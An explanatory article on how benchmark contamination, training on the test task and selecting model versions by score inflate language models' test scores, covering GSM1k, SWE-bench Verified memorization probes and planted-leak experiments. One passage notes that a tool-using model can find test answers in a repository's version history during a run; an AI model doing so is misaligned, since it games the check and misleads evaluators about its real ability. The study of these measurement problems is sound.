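# Benchmark contamination and overfitting as an explanation for AI models' uneven performance

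## How a test score can overstate what a model can do

Benchmark contamination occurs when an AI model's training data includes a test's questions or answers. Overfitting to a benchmark is a broader problem, in which a model does better on a particular test than on new questions of the same kind because its developers trained it on that test or chose it for its score there. Researchers and critics cite both to explain why large language models, the systems behind chatbots and coding assistants, score highly on hard public tests but fail at ordinary work that looks easier. If training on the questions raised a model's score, the score overstates the model's ability, which explains part of the gap.

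### What a benchmark measures

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which researchers use to compare models. MMLU has 14,042 college-level multiple-choice questions, GSM8K has grade-school arithmetic word problems, and HumanEval has short programming exercises graded by running the model's code. In his essay *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, Moritz Hardt, a computer scientist at the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, describes the basic method. Researchers split the data into a training set and a test set, let developers use the training set however they like, and rank the models on the test set.

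Because of the split, the score can estimate how the model would do on questions it did not train on. The score is useful for that estimate, since the answers to those particular 14,042 questions already exist. If the test set is untouched, the estimate has a margin of error like an opinion poll's. A model with a true accuracy of 80% will usually score within about 2.5 points of 80 on a test of 1,000 questions, and a longer test narrows the margin. Leaked questions all push the score upward, so a longer test cannot correct the error they cause.

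According to statistical theory, test sets should be kept hidden. Machine learning researchers put them on the internet instead, and for a long time this did little harm. Hardt points to CIFAR-10, a set of tiny images that appears in more than 15,000 papers. Popular models still rank in largely the same order on it as on ImageNet, the much larger image benchmark that drove progress in the 2010s. Their accuracies, however, did not carry over even between similar datasets. Language models now train on huge crawls of the web, where the test sets are also published, and outside evaluators no longer know or control what is in the training data.

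### Four routes to an inflated score

In *LLM Benchmark Datasets Should Be Contamination-Resistant*, Al-Lawati, Lucas and colleagues (2026) regard it as nearly inevitable that exact test questions will end up in the training data, because developers now collect almost all the text they can find. People copy a new benchmark into code repositories, forums and derived datasets soon after its release, so decontamination (filtering test questions out of the training data) has to catch many copies.

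The amount of leakage varies enormously between models. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) compares four recent open base models, which have not yet been trained to act as assistants. It gives each model zero credit for every test question that had leaked to it and averages the results over 20 benchmark entries. DeepSeek-V4-Flash-Base drops only from 77.95 to 76.48, while ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base drops from 85.17 to 68.55 and goes from first of the four to last. On HumanEval alone, ERNIE drops from 100 to 3.66. HumanEval has 164 problems, and 3.66% of them is six, so only six problems had not leaked, and the model solved all six. The 3.66 therefore measures how much of the test leaked and is almost no use for judging how well the model programs, because the model might have solved some of the other 158 problems even if they had not leaked.

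A model can learn the answer to a test question from a training item that is worded differently. *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization* (Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues, 2026) calls the training item a **semantic duplicate** if learning to solve it is enough to solve the test question. In one of the paper's examples, a test problem asks for a function that flattens a nested list, and a training document contains a differently written function that does the same job. Decontamination filters miss most of this "soft" contamination because they usually look for matching strings of words. *Silicon Bureaucracy and AI Test-Oriented Education* (2026) lists other forms in which a question can remain in the training data after its text is deleted, including fragments of solutions, discussion threads and synthetic data.

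**Training on the test task.** Even when no test questions leak, developers may train a model on the same type of material as the benchmark, such as thousands of other multiple-choice questions. Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2024), who coined the term in *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*, do not regard the practice as cheating, but they show that it distorts comparisons between models. Among 53 base models, those trained after November 2023 beat older ones by about 7 points on MMLU and 17 on GSM8K for the same amount of compute. After the researchers gave every model the same extra training on task material, both gaps fell below one point.

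A second experiment suggests that leaked questions were not the main cause. On two other benchmarks, ARC and HellaSwag, newer and older models performed equally well when a model's answer was taken to be the text it assigned the highest probability. When the researchers recast the same questions as MMLU-style multiple choice, the newer models led by 12 and 11 points. If the newer models had memorized the questions, they should have led in the original format too, so they had apparently learned how to take that type of test instead.

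**Choosing among versions by their score.** Developers build many versions of a model and keep the one that scores best. Suppose ten versions all have a true accuracy of 70%, and each takes a 500-question test. If chance affects each score independently, the best of them will score about 73% on average, and a developer who publishes only that score overstates the model by three points even if no test questions leaked into training. Versions of one model tend to get many of the same questions right and wrong, so the real gain is usually smaller. *BAITBENCH* (2026) describes the general mechanism as information that arrives through the evaluator rather than the data when someone queries the same test set repeatedly. Developers can also select by score much earlier, when they choose training data. According to Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues, Google chose the mix of training data for its Gemma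 models partly by benchmark results.

Angulo, Yeste and Espinos-Morato (2026), in *Benchmark Contamination*, sort leaks by the countermeasure each one defeats, and conclude that keeping a test set private stops only the leak of the questions themselves. A model may still have trained on the public material the questions were based on, or on questions that differ only in their numbers. They add that a model with tools can also find the answers during the test, for instance in the version history of the code it is supposed to repair. This depends on the individual test run, so a benchmark's author cannot rule it out in advance.

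### How much a leak can add

A simple model covers the cases in which particular questions have leaked. Let c be the share of test questions that leaked, a the model's true accuracy, and m its accuracy on the leaked questions. Then

observed score = (1 − c)a + cm

and, after subtracting a,

inflation = c(m − a).

A leak therefore matters only so far as it turns wrong answers into right ones. Take a test of which a quarter has leaked (c = 0.25) and a model that answers every leaked question correctly (m = 1):

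| True accuracy | Observed score | Inflation |
|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | 0.475 | 17.5 points |
| 0.60 | 0.70 | 10 points |
| 0.80 | 0.85 | 5 points |
| 0.95 | 0.9625 | 1.25 points |

Leaked questions can't raise a strong model's score much, because it would have solved most of them anyway. *Contamination Inflates Scores but Rarely Reorders Large Language Model Leaderboards* (2026) cites earlier reports of inflation ranging from a few points to twenty. For a model with a true accuracy of 0.60 to gain twenty points, half the test would have to leak and the model would have to recall that half perfectly. Above a true accuracy of 0.80, a twenty-point gain is arithmetically impossible. The same arithmetic suggests why leaderboards might keep their order. If every model answers the leaked questions perfectly, the ranking can change only when more of the test leaks to some models than to others. When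 the same share leaks to all of them, the gaps between their scores shrink by that share and the ranking stays the same.

Giving ERNIE zero credit for leaked questions subtracts too much from its score, because it removes the whole term cm from the formula when the inflation is only c(m − a). ERNIE's true average therefore lies between 68.55 and 85.17, so its fall to last place is possible but not established.

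A model may not recall every test answer it saw in training. *LeakScale* (Singh, 2026) measured the effect of exposure directly, using new tasks with four options each. The right option depended on a private fact that no model could work out, so an unexposed model could only guess. Singh trained two adapters (small sets of added weights) for each model and subject, each on the answers to a different half of the tasks, and compared accuracy on every task with and without exposure. Although each training record appeared 32 times, accuracy rose only from about 25% to between 28% and 36%, a gain of 3.2 to 10.7 points. Most of the gain remained when the tasks were reworded. The size of the gain is specific to this setup, and on database queries the effect was more than three times larger for Gemma 4 31B than for Mistral 7B. A leaked solution to a mathematics problem could also teach a method,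 which these arbitrary facts could not. Even so, the experiment shows that finding a question in the training data is not enough to determine how much it raised the score.

The formula also assumes that leaked questions are as hard as the rest. *The Benchmark Ceiling* (2026) argues that easy ones leak more often, and Spiesberger and colleagues found the same tendency in CodeForces, a collection of competitive programming problems. If so, the formula should subtract the accuracy the model would have had on the leaked questions without the leak. If that accuracy was 0.80 while overall accuracy was 0.60, a leak of a quarter of the test adds 5 points instead of 10.

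This arithmetic doesn't cover training on the test task or choosing by score, because neither involves a distinct set of leaked questions. Well-known researchers have also mentioned these two most often when discussing uneven performance.

### Who makes the claim

Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI who now runs Safe Superintelligence, offered a version of this explanation in a November 2025 interview with Dwarkesh Patel. He was puzzled that models could do so well on hard evaluations yet, when a user asked them to fix a bug, introduce a second bug and then bring back the first. One of his explanations concerned reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and its weights are adjusted based on how each attempt is graded. Sutskever thought that when companies choose which tasks to build for this training, their researchers "take inspiration from the evals", mostly without meaning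 to. He said this "could explain a lot of what's going on".

Sutskever added the premise that models generalize poorly. He illustrated it with two students of competitive programming. One practises for 10,000 hours and memorizes every technique, while the other practises for 100 hours and also does well. Sutskever and Patel agreed that the second would have the better career, and Sutskever said that today's models resemble the first.

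Andrej Karpathy, another early member of OpenAI, made a similar complaint a month later in *2025 LLM Year in Review*. Reinforcement learning works best where a computer can check the answer, and a benchmark is almost by definition a set of tasks with checkable answers. Karpathy wrote that teams at the laboratories inevitably build training environments that closely resemble the benchmarks, and that models then improve sharply on those kinds of tasks. He concluded that "Training on the test set is a new art form", but he and Sutskever both mainly describe training on the test task, which doesn't require leaked questions. Both men know the industry from the inside, but neither offered a measurement.

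Hardt writes in his essay that a worse model may outscore a better one simply because it "crammed better for the test". He thinks evaluators can correct for this by giving every model the same preparation before the test, as his study with Dominguez-Olmedo and Dorner did. Quanta Magazine's *He Wants AI Benchmarking To Be a Science, Not a Dark Art* (2026) reports that he considers benchmarks fundamentally broken but not beyond repair, and repeats his description of them as "the mistake that made machine learning".

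*Why machines will still not rule the world* (2026), which is sceptical of AI, concedes that not every high score is contaminated, but argues that a score is weak evidence of capability because it is rarely possible to rule contamination out. It cites a review of 55 studies that found no detection method reliable across all types of contamination. On this argument, the burden of proof falls on whoever reports the score. This is a reason to doubt scores, but it does not show how much they are inflated. *AI in 2025*, a review of the year on an online forum, also leaves this open, treating apparent progress as an unknown mixture of real ability, hidden contamination and tuning to benchmarks.

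### What the claim predicts, and its rivals

If contamination and overfitting explain the unevenness, models should score lower on a matched new test, meaning one written to equal an existing benchmark in style and difficulty. GSM1k, for example, is a set of new arithmetic problems modelled on GSM8K. The drop should be larger for models with more exposure to the old questions, and the gains from that exposure should help little on other benchmarks or in other work.

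The four routes do not all make these predictions equally, which matters when a retest finds no fall:

| Route | Would a text-matching filter catch it? | Would the score fall on a matched new test? |
|---|---|---|
| Exact test questions | Usually | Yes |
| Semantic duplicates | Rarely | Only in part, if the gain extends to unseen questions of the same kind |
| Training on the test task | No | Hardly, since the new test has the same format |
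| Choosing versions by score | No | Yes, by the amount that was luck |

A model can pass a retest on new questions even if much of its score comes from practice on that type of question. Training on duplicates of some test items can improve a model's performance on the rest of the benchmark but not on related benchmarks, which Spiesberger and colleagues call shallow generalization.

Other causes can produce some of the same results. Tests contain faulty questions, with wrong answer keys or ambiguous wording. If 2% of the old questions and 6% of the new ones are faulty, a flawless model may score four points lower on the new questions even if none of the old ones leaked into its training data.

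A model may also score lower on the new questions because they are harder, or because the rewriting changed them in some other way unrelated to memory. *CleanScore* (2026) reports that even uncontaminated base models lose about 21 points on paraphrased questions from HellaSwag, a test of everyday inference. A retest therefore needs a control, such as a model that could not have trained on the old questions or a group of people who take both versions.

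The remaining rival explanation is that models really are weak on unfamiliar tasks. If so, the score is accurate for the kind of question in the benchmark, and the mistake is expecting it to hold for other kinds. A matched new test can distinguish narrow skill from memorization, because a model with a real but narrow skill should keep its score on the new questions. The test distinguishes narrow skill less clearly from the effects of training on the test task. Sutskever's account depends on both, since training aimed at the evaluations would do little harm if models could apply what they learned to other work.

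## Retesting models on new questions

Researchers in image recognition worked out how to run such a retest before language models became prominent. They had tuned their models against the same CIFAR-10 and ImageNet test images for almost a decade, which might have inflated the scores. In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) built new test sets by repeating the original procedure as closely as they could, using the same image sources and the same instructions for labellers. The new sets had 2,000 images for CIFAR-10 and 10,000 for ImageNet. Every model did worse on the new images, by 3 to 15 points on CIFAR-10 and 11 to 14 on ImageNet.

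To find the cause, they split the change in a model's error rate, L, into three parts:

L(S) − L(S′) = [L(S) − L(D)] + [L(D) − L(D′)] + [L(D′) − L(S′)]

S and S′ are the old and new test sets, and D and D′ are the much larger pools of possible images that they represent. The first bracket measures overfitting to the old test images, the second measures the difference in difficulty between the pools, and the third measures the effect of chance in which images were drawn. With 10,000 images, chance accounts for about one point, so overfitting or difficulty must have caused the rest.

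The newest models fell least on CIFAR-10, though they should have fallen furthest if a decade of tuning had caused the drops. The best model dropped from 98.4% to 95.5%, while a method that predates modern neural networks dropped from 85.6% to 73.1%. The ranking of models hardly changed on either benchmark. Recht and colleagues concluded that the new images were slightly harder. When they kept only the easiest candidate images, the ImageNet scores returned almost exactly to their old level. Scores can therefore fall by 11 points with little or no overfitting.

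### How Scale AI built GSM1k

*A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic* (Zhang, Da and colleagues, 2024) applied this design to GSM8K, then the standard test of elementary mathematics. The researchers worked at Scale AI, which supplies AI developers with training data and evaluations, and spent about $180,000 on human annotators. Each annotator saw three GSM8K problems that took the same number of steps to solve and wrote a new one with that number of steps, without help from a language model.

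Reviewers checked the problems, a second group solved them without seeing the answers, and an internal team audited what was left. Of 2,108 problems, 1,419 passed the second solve, and 1,375 of those passed the audit. The researchers then discarded another 170 so that the answers would be about as large as GSM8K's, because models make more mistakes with large numbers, which left 1,205 problems in the final test.

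The researchers checked in three ways whether the new test, GSM1k, matched GSM8K. First, 19 people tried to pick out the one new problem from sets that also held four GSM8K problems. They were right in 21.83% of 1,205 attempts. Guessing would give 20%, and chance could explain the difference. Second, 14 people solved as many problems as they could in 15 minutes, averaging 4.07 from GSM8K and 4.36 from GSM1k. Third, GPT-2 and GPT-NeoX-20B, two models trained only on text from before GSM8K's release, did about equally well on both tests.

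The last two checks could have missed a difference in difficulty. Individual results in the timed test varied by about one problem, so a test of 14 people could easily have missed a small difference. The largest GPT-2 model solved under 1% of either test, which is too little to show which set is harder. *Excess Separability* (2026) proposes treating the two sets as well matched if superficial features of the questions are not enough to tell them apart.

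### What the retest found

Zhang and colleagues tested 63 models and model versions, sending questions to the commercial ones between April and July 2024. They gave each model five worked examples from GSM8K's training set before every question, and a program compared the last number in the response with the correct answer. The largest drop in accuracy from the old questions to the new ones was 8 points. Microsoft's Phi models and the French company Mistral's models did better on the old questions at almost every size. Frontier models' accuracy fell little or not at all.

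| Model | GSM8K (%) | GSM1k (%) | Fall (points) | Fall with a different prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yi-6B-Chat | 43.7 | 35.7 | 8.0 | 5.8 |
| Math-Shepherd-Mistral-7B | 82.6 | 75.4 | 7.2 | 7.4 |
| Phi-2 | 56.6 | 50.4 | 6.3 | 3.4 |
| Llama 3 8B Instruct | 75.2 | 69.0 | 6.2 | 2.3 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro (April) | 89.7 | 89.2 | 0.5 | 3.5 |
| GPT-4o | 93.1 | 92.9 | 0.2 | −1.2 |
| Mistral Large | 85.3 | 85.4 | −0.1 | −1.7 |
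| Claude 3 Opus | 80.2 | 82.4 | −2.2 | −0.6 |

The last column comes from a second run, which used worked examples from outside GSM8K and a slightly different answer format. The same model families tended to score lower on the new questions, but the size of a model's drop often changed by several points. DeepSeek-Math, which is not in the table, went from scoring 3.1 points higher on the new questions to scoring 6.4 points lower. Its GSM8K score rose from 18.7% to 76.0% between the runs, so it probably lost most of its marks in the first run because of how its answers were formatted. A gap measured with one prompt is therefore weak evidence about any one model, while Math-Shepherd's gap is much better evidence because it was about 7 points in both runs.

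Chance also limits what the smaller gaps can show. GSM8K's test set has 1,319 questions. For a model that is right 90% of the time on both tests, the standard error of the difference is

√(0.9 × 0.1 / 1,319 + 0.9 × 0.1 / 1,205) ≈ 0.012

or 1.2 points, so chance alone will often produce a gap of two points in either direction. At 50% accuracy the standard error is 2.0 points. The falls at the top of the table are too large for chance to be a likely cause, but the median fall across all 63 models, 1.7 points, would mean little for a single model.

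Even so, 52 of the 63 models did better on the old test. Mild overfitting may have been common, or GSM1k may have been slightly harder for models than for people. The questions drawn for GSM1k may also have been a little hard by chance, which would have lowered all the scores.

Even the overfitted models kept most of their scores when retested on new problems. Phi-2 solved half of the new problems, which was about nine-tenths of its GSM8K score. Llama 2 70B, which has more than 25 times as many parameters, solved only slightly more.

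### Whether memorization caused the falls

A language model assigns a probability to each next piece of text, and it usually assigns higher probabilities to text it has trained on. Zhang and colleagues used this to look for leaked questions. For each model they calculated the average log-likelihood of the GSM8K test set per character:

(1/c) Σ log p(xᵢ | x₍<ᵢ₎)

Here xᵢ is the next piece of text, x₍<ᵢ₎ is everything before it, and c is the number of characters. Dividing by c allows comparison of models that split text into pieces of different lengths. If models had memorized the test, those with higher values should have had larger drops in score on GSM1k.

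The two measures were correlated, but only loosely. The relationship is reported as a Spearman r² of 0.36 in the paper's abstract, but in the body 0.36 is the correlation itself, with a p-value of 0.03. A model's rank on one measure accounts for 36% of the variation in its rank on the other if the abstract is right, but only 13% if the body is right. The body is more plausible, because an r² of 0.36 implies a correlation of 0.6, which would have produced a much smaller p-value across a few dozen models.

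The exceptions suggest that memorization was only part of the cause. Math-Shepherd's score had one of the largest falls, but its likelihood was fairly low. Its developers had trained it with a second model that graded each step of a solution, and Zhang and colleagues suspect that it learned GSM8K's correct reasoning from the grades, even if the questions never appeared in the training data. The Llemma models had high likelihoods, but their scores barely fell. Their training data are public and contain a few GSM8K examples, so a small leak doesn't necessarily raise the score. Two versions of Mistral's Mixtral 8x22B had the highest and lowest likelihoods, but their scores fell by similar amounts.

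The paper suggests two other causes: training on data similar to the benchmark, and choosing the final version of a model by its GSM8K score. The second could account for a typical fall but not for the largest ones, such as Math-Shepherd's. If a developer made ten versions that were each 80% accurate, and chance affected each score independently, the highest score on a test of 1,319 questions would overstate accuracy by about 1.7 points on average. Training data modelled closely on GSM8K, including semantic duplicates of its questions, is a better candidate for the rest.

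Shrestha, Kim and Ross (2025), in *Mathematical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, looked for memorization by writing 50 versions of each of 100 GSM8K problems, replacing every number with another with the same number of digits. Gemma 2 2B's rate of logical errors was 6 percentage points higher on the altered questions than on the originals. The rate rose by 4 points for Mistral 7B and about 1 for GPT-4o, but fell for Phi-3 Mini and Llama 3.2 3B. This design keeps the problems almost equally hard, but with 100 originals, a single question changes a model's original error rate by one point.

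A statistical correction can account for differences in difficulty between old and new tests. In *ConStat*, Dekoninck, Müller and Vechev (2024) argue that comparing the raw scores is valid only if the two tests are equally hard, which they think is rarely true. They ran 20 reference models on an old benchmark and a new version of it, then used the results to predict any other model's score on the old benchmark from its score on the new one. If a model beats this prediction by more than chance would explain, its score on the old benchmark is inflated.

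Dekoninck and colleagues found inflated scores in versions of Mistral, Llama and Yi across four benchmarks that included GSM8K. They call such inflation contamination, whatever its cause, so their result covers overfitting in general. Their method only compares a model with its peers and would therefore miss any inflation that all of them share.

### Why frontier models hardly fell

Zhang and colleagues offer two explanations for the frontier result. The strongest models may reason well enough to solve new problems even if they trained on GSM8K, or their developers may have been more careful to keep it out of the training data. The researchers lean towards the first because Mistral Large was the only Mistral model in their study with no sign of overfitting, and they think it unlikely that the company protected only its largest model from contamination.

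The argument is reasonable, but a leak also adds less to a stronger model's score, which could explain much of the same pattern. If Phi-2's whole drop came from leaked questions that it recalled perfectly, about 13% of the test would have had to leak. The same leak would have raised Mistral Large's score by only 1.9 points, and random variation could mask a gap that small at that level of accuracy.

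If a fifth of the test had leaked and GPT-4o had recalled it perfectly, its score would have risen by 1.4 points, again too little to detect reliably. The retest therefore can't establish that frontier developers kept GSM8K out of their training data. But if the two tests are equally hard, only about two of GPT-4o's 93 points could plausibly have come from familiarity with the old questions.

Later results on GSM1k support a similar limit. Scale AI's *Math* leaderboard, which the company stopped maintaining in January 2025, lists GSM1k scores of 96.60% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 95.60% for Llama 3.1 405B and 93.94% for Mistral Large 2. It does not list matching GSM8K scores, so readers cannot use it to calculate a drop from GSM8K to GSM1k. But a model that solves 96.6% of unfamiliar problems could gain at most 3.4 percentage points from having already seen problems of the same difficulty.

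People also picked out the final answers by hand for this leaderboard, so models no longer lost marks for answering in the wrong format. This raised Claude 3 Opus's score from 82.4% in the original study to 95.19%, a gain larger than any model's drop on the new questions in that study.

Zhang and colleagues had promised to publish all of GSM1k once three open models with different origins reached 95%, or by June 2025 at the latest. Only 50 questions were public when the leaderboard closed. Scale AI has since posted a test file of more than 1,000 rows in its *gsm1k* repository on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models and data. The repository gives no release date, and its licence field is blank, although the researchers had promised an open licence. Developers can now train on the questions, so a high GSM1k score from a 2026 model is not good evidence of how it performs on unseen problems.

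### Hidden and newly written tests in 2026

Keeping a test private is one way to avoid that problem, but Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, a study presented at the International Conference on Machine Learning, found that it did not keep benchmarks useful for longer. They examined 60 language benchmarks for saturation, the point at which a test no longer distinguishes the best models. Their index is

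saturation = exp(−R²)

where R is the gap between the best and fifth-best scores divided by its standard error. An index of 0.7 or more, which 29 of the 60 benchmarks reached, means that the gap is smaller than about 0.6 standard errors. The formula deliberately exaggerates the uncertainty of long tests, treating one with 10,000 questions as if it had 100. If the best models score about 90% on such a test, it counts as saturated when they are within roughly 2.5 points of one another.

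Akhtar and colleagues found that private benchmarks were about as saturated as public ones, and they rejected the hypothesis that hiding test data slows saturation. But their sample had 56 public benchmarks and only four private ones. Finding two of four benchmarks saturated would be unsurprising whether the true saturation rate was 25% or 75%, so the data can't rule out that hiding test data helps a lot.

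If the finding holds up, scores can converge near the top even when models have had no chance to memorize published answers. This could happen because the models have mastered the task or because developers trained them on similar material, and saturation alone does not show which.

The International Mathematical Olympiad rules out recall more firmly, because its six problems are new each year. Systems from the Chinese companies Huawei and Xiaohongshu achieved perfect scores at the 2026 contest, according to ABC Color's *IA alcanza puntaje perfecto en Olimpiada Internacional de Matemáticas* (2026). The best AI systems had scored 35 out of 42 a year earlier, according to Chen's *RedNote’s AI model is first to achieve flawless score at maths Olympiad* (2026). Neither of the 2026 systems could have trained on that year's problems or their solutions, although a new problem can resemble an older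 one.

The result is weaker evidence of how well these systems would do outside competition mathematics. Decades of past Olympiad problems are public, and a developer can train on them without seeing any of the new ones. 钟 (2026) reports in *华为小艺AI以满分42分摘得IMO 2026金牌，AI智能体首次满分攻克国际数学奥赛* that Huawei entered an agent system optimized for competitions rather than a general-purpose model. A perfect score shows that the system can solve very hard unfamiliar problems of this type, but specialized preparation may have contributed a great deal.

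ARC-AGI-3 is designed to make such preparation harder by using interactive puzzles whose rules the player has to work out. When the test came out in March 2026, the ARC Prize Foundation reported in *ARC-AGI-3* that people could solve all of its environments, while frontier models scored under 1%. By November, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had reached 70.3% on the standard setup, and switching to a setup adapted for OpenAI's models raised its score by almost 30 points, to 100%, according to ARC Prize results that Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (2026).

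The foundation does not publish the environments it uses for official scores, so a model can't have learned their solutions from the web. It does publish sample environments, and developers can build thousands of similar puzzles for reinforcement learning. Karpathy says laboratories do this for benchmarks in general. The rise of about 70 points in eight months could come from broader ability, practice on this type of puzzle, or both, and testing models on a matched set of new puzzles would not distinguish between these explanations.

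## Finding leaked questions and leaking them on purpose

A retest can show that a model does worse on new questions, but not whether leaked questions caused the difference. Researchers have looked for leaks more directly by probing released models and searching training data. They have also deliberately trained models on test questions to measure how much a known leak raises a score.

### Memorized fixes in SWE-bench Verified

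SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 programming tasks that OpenAI published in August 2024. Each task is based on a resolved problem report from one of 12 open-source Python projects. A model receives the report and the code from before the fix, and has to change the code so that it passes tests the model can't see. The developers' own fix is the reference answer, and anyone can read it online.

OpenAI stopped reporting scores on the benchmark in February 2026 and gave contamination as one of two reasons in *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026). The company had GPT-5 question GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash about every task. GPT-5 had the task description, the tests and the reference fix, and 15 turns to try different ways of drawing out the details. One judge model graded how much each answer revealed about the task,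 and another checked that GPT-5 had not given too much away.

All three models had memorized some of the tasks. GPT-5.2 reproduced a fix to the Django web framework when given a fragment of the task description. Claude Opus 4.5 named the file and function that another fix had changed and quoted a comment from the code word for word. Gemini 3 Flash produced details of a task's description and fix from its identification number alone.

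OpenAI published one such transcript per model but did not say how many tasks each model could recall, so the probe does not show what share of the benchmark leaked. A model might also recall a fix under persistent questioning but not use it while solving the task.

OpenAI also dropped the benchmark because of faulty tasks, which provide better evidence that leaks affected scores. The company audited 138 tasks that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six software engineers reviewed each task, and they found serious faults in 82 of them (59.4%). In 35.5% of the audited tasks, the tests required a particular implementation that the description did not mention, and in another 18.8% they checked for features that nobody had requested.

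GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. One required a parameter called "edit_only", which the task description did not explicitly ask for. GPT-5.2's written reasoning included the detail that Django had added this parameter around version 4.1. If leaked knowledge explains all 31 successes, it raised the model's score by 6.2 points through these tasks alone, though some may have been lucky guesses.

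Leaks matter most on faulty tasks like these, because even a strong model is unlikely to guess an unstated requirement. Faulty tests also lower scores by rejecting correct work. The 82 faulty tasks make up 16.4% of the benchmark, so a model with no leaked knowledge could hardly score above 84%. The record in February was 80.9%. Because leaks raise the same scores that bad tests lower, it is hard to correct for either one separately.

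### Why SWE-Bench Pro does not measure the leak

OpenAI recommended that developers switch to SWE-Bench Pro, a newer benchmark with longer and more realistic tasks. The same kind of probe had found fewer and milder signs of contamination there, and no model had reproduced a complete fix. Later in 2026, the company withdrew the recommendation in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, after estimating that about 30% of the tasks were broken. Of the 731 public tasks, a review by AI agents and a researcher found 200 broken, while software engineers found 249. Some tests were too strict, and others were so lax that an incomplete fix could pass.

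The best score on those 731 tasks had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. If 30% of the tasks are broken, the other 70% can contribute at most 70 points, so the best model must have passed at least a third of the broken ones. Some of these passes probably came from lax tests, which the engineers considered the main fault in 9.4% of the tasks. Others could have come from lucky guesses or leaked knowledge.

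The gap between a model's scores on Verified and Pro doesn't measure how much a leak inflated its Verified score, because the tests also differ in other ways. Pro's tasks are harder and come from a different set of projects, and a different share of them are faulty. The best score on Pro started more than 50 points below the best on Verified, then rose almost to the level that Verified's had reached in February. Verified still contained the leaked material, so a large part of the original gap must have come from something else, most likely Pro's harder tasks. Models then improved on those tasks through general progress, practice on similar ones or exposure to Pro itself.

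Detection methods are also unreliable unless a question leaked many times. Wei, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Correcting test set contamination by spiking the training data*, evaluated several methods that look for signs of memorization in the probabilities a model assigns to a text. They used models with 8 billion parameters whose developers had planted test questions in the training data a known number of times. Given one leaked and one unleaked question, the methods picked the leaked one 52% to 56% of the time if it had appeared once, barely better than chance. They were right 66% to 79% of the time after 16 appearances and almost always after 64 or more.

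Wei and colleagues therefore propose that developers plant a few test questions in every training run. A developer could calibrate a simple detector on about ten of these known leaks, then use the detector to correct the model's score.

### Planting copies of a whole test

In *Test Set Contamination of Generative Evaluations*, Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2026) planted far larger leaks. They trained models of 34 million to 344 million parameters from scratch on web text mixed with 0 to 3,162 copies of the MATH test set, which contains 5,000 competition problems with worked solutions. Scores changed little with up to 10 copies but jumped at around 100.

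The test set contains about 1.4 million tokens (short pieces of text), and each model trained on 20 tokens per parameter. A hundred copies of the test set therefore made up about 2% of the largest model's training data and about 20% of the smallest's.

The models had memorized the solutions without learning to do the mathematics. When the researchers reworded the questions, or kept the wording and changed the numbers, accuracy fell to nearly zero, which is also what uncontaminated models scored.

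Raising the temperature, a setting that controls how randomly a model chooses each token, also disrupted recall of the original questions. Going from 0 to 1 roughly halved the scores of lightly contaminated models but cut those of heavily contaminated ones by a factor of up to 40. The effect was strongest for long solutions, because one wrong token can disrupt recall of the rest of a memorized text. A leak that greatly inflates a score at one temperature can therefore have almost no effect at another.

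Even a single copy made the test set's text easier for most of the models to predict, but it barely changed their scores. A likelihood test like the one Zhang and colleagues ran on GSM8K could therefore detect a leak that had not raised the score.

The effect of contamination also weakened as training continued. When Schaeffer and colleagues trained models on up to 16 times as much text, all of it new, clean models became better at predicting the MATH solutions and heavily contaminated models became worse. Fine-tuning on MATH's official practice problems similarly helped models that had seen few copies of the test and harmed those that had seen more than ten.

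In *How Much Can We Forget about Data Contamination?*, Bordt, Srinivas and colleagues (2025) found the same dilution on multiple-choice benchmarks. With enough further training, even 12 repetitions of a question could stop making a significant difference. They concluded that models need to train on new text to forget, and that many earlier studies found more lasting memories because they did not keep supplying new text. Planted questions raised the accuracy of OLMo-7B, a larger open model, by 17 points on average, so a leak can matter a lot if little new text follows it.

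According to *The Contamination Paradox*, how much of a test a model memorizes depends on its number of parameters and on how much memorizing would reduce its training error. That reduction depends on the test's share of the training data. Frontier models have far more parameters than the models in these experiments, but the test's share of their data is usually tiny. For MATH to make up 2% of a 30-trillion-token training set, it would have to appear more than 400,000 times. But the later stages of training use much less data. In a fine-tuning set of 10 billion tokens, about 140 copies would make up 2%, and the model might train on little new text afterward.

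Using small models also limits what the experiment can show about generalization. They could solve almost no MATH problems at the start, so they had little mathematical skill for the leaked solutions to build on. A larger model might learn a method from those solutions. The facts that Singh planted in larger models still raised scores by 2.8 to 5.6 points after he changed the database structure or programming interface in each task, but an arbitrary fact remains useful however the question is presented.

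### Duplicates in different words

Spiesberger and colleagues studied larger models and looked for leaks that had occurred naturally. Olmo 3's developers publish its training data, and the researchers searched all the data from the later stages of training and a 1% sample of the rest. A program found the passages closest in meaning to each test question, and Google's Gemini models judged which of them were semantic duplicates. The researchers found at least one semantic duplicate for every problem in MBPP, a set of short Python exercises, and for 76% of CodeForces problems.

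The researchers regard both figures as minimums because they searched so little of the early training data. However, false matches could have inflated the CodeForces figure. With 100 candidate passages per problem, a judge that wrongly accepted 1% of them would flag 63% of problems even if there were no duplicates. A second, stronger judge reviewed the accepted pairs, which should have removed many errors. The MBPP figure is less likely to be inflated, because about 40% of the closest passages were duplicates.

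Existing filters would have removed few of these passages. The most effective one, which OpenAI used for GPT-4, searches for matching strings of 50 characters and caught 6.5% of the CodeForces duplicates. All the filters together caught 10.9% of the CodeForces duplicates and 0.6% of the MBPP duplicates.

Exact copies of about half the puzzles in ZebraLogic, a logic benchmark, also went unnoticed in the data for Olmo 3's reinforcement learning. Olmo 3's developers have since fixed the error. The model's ZebraLogic score rose from 28.4% to 32.9% during that stage of training. Even if the leak caused the whole rise, it added only 4.5 points.

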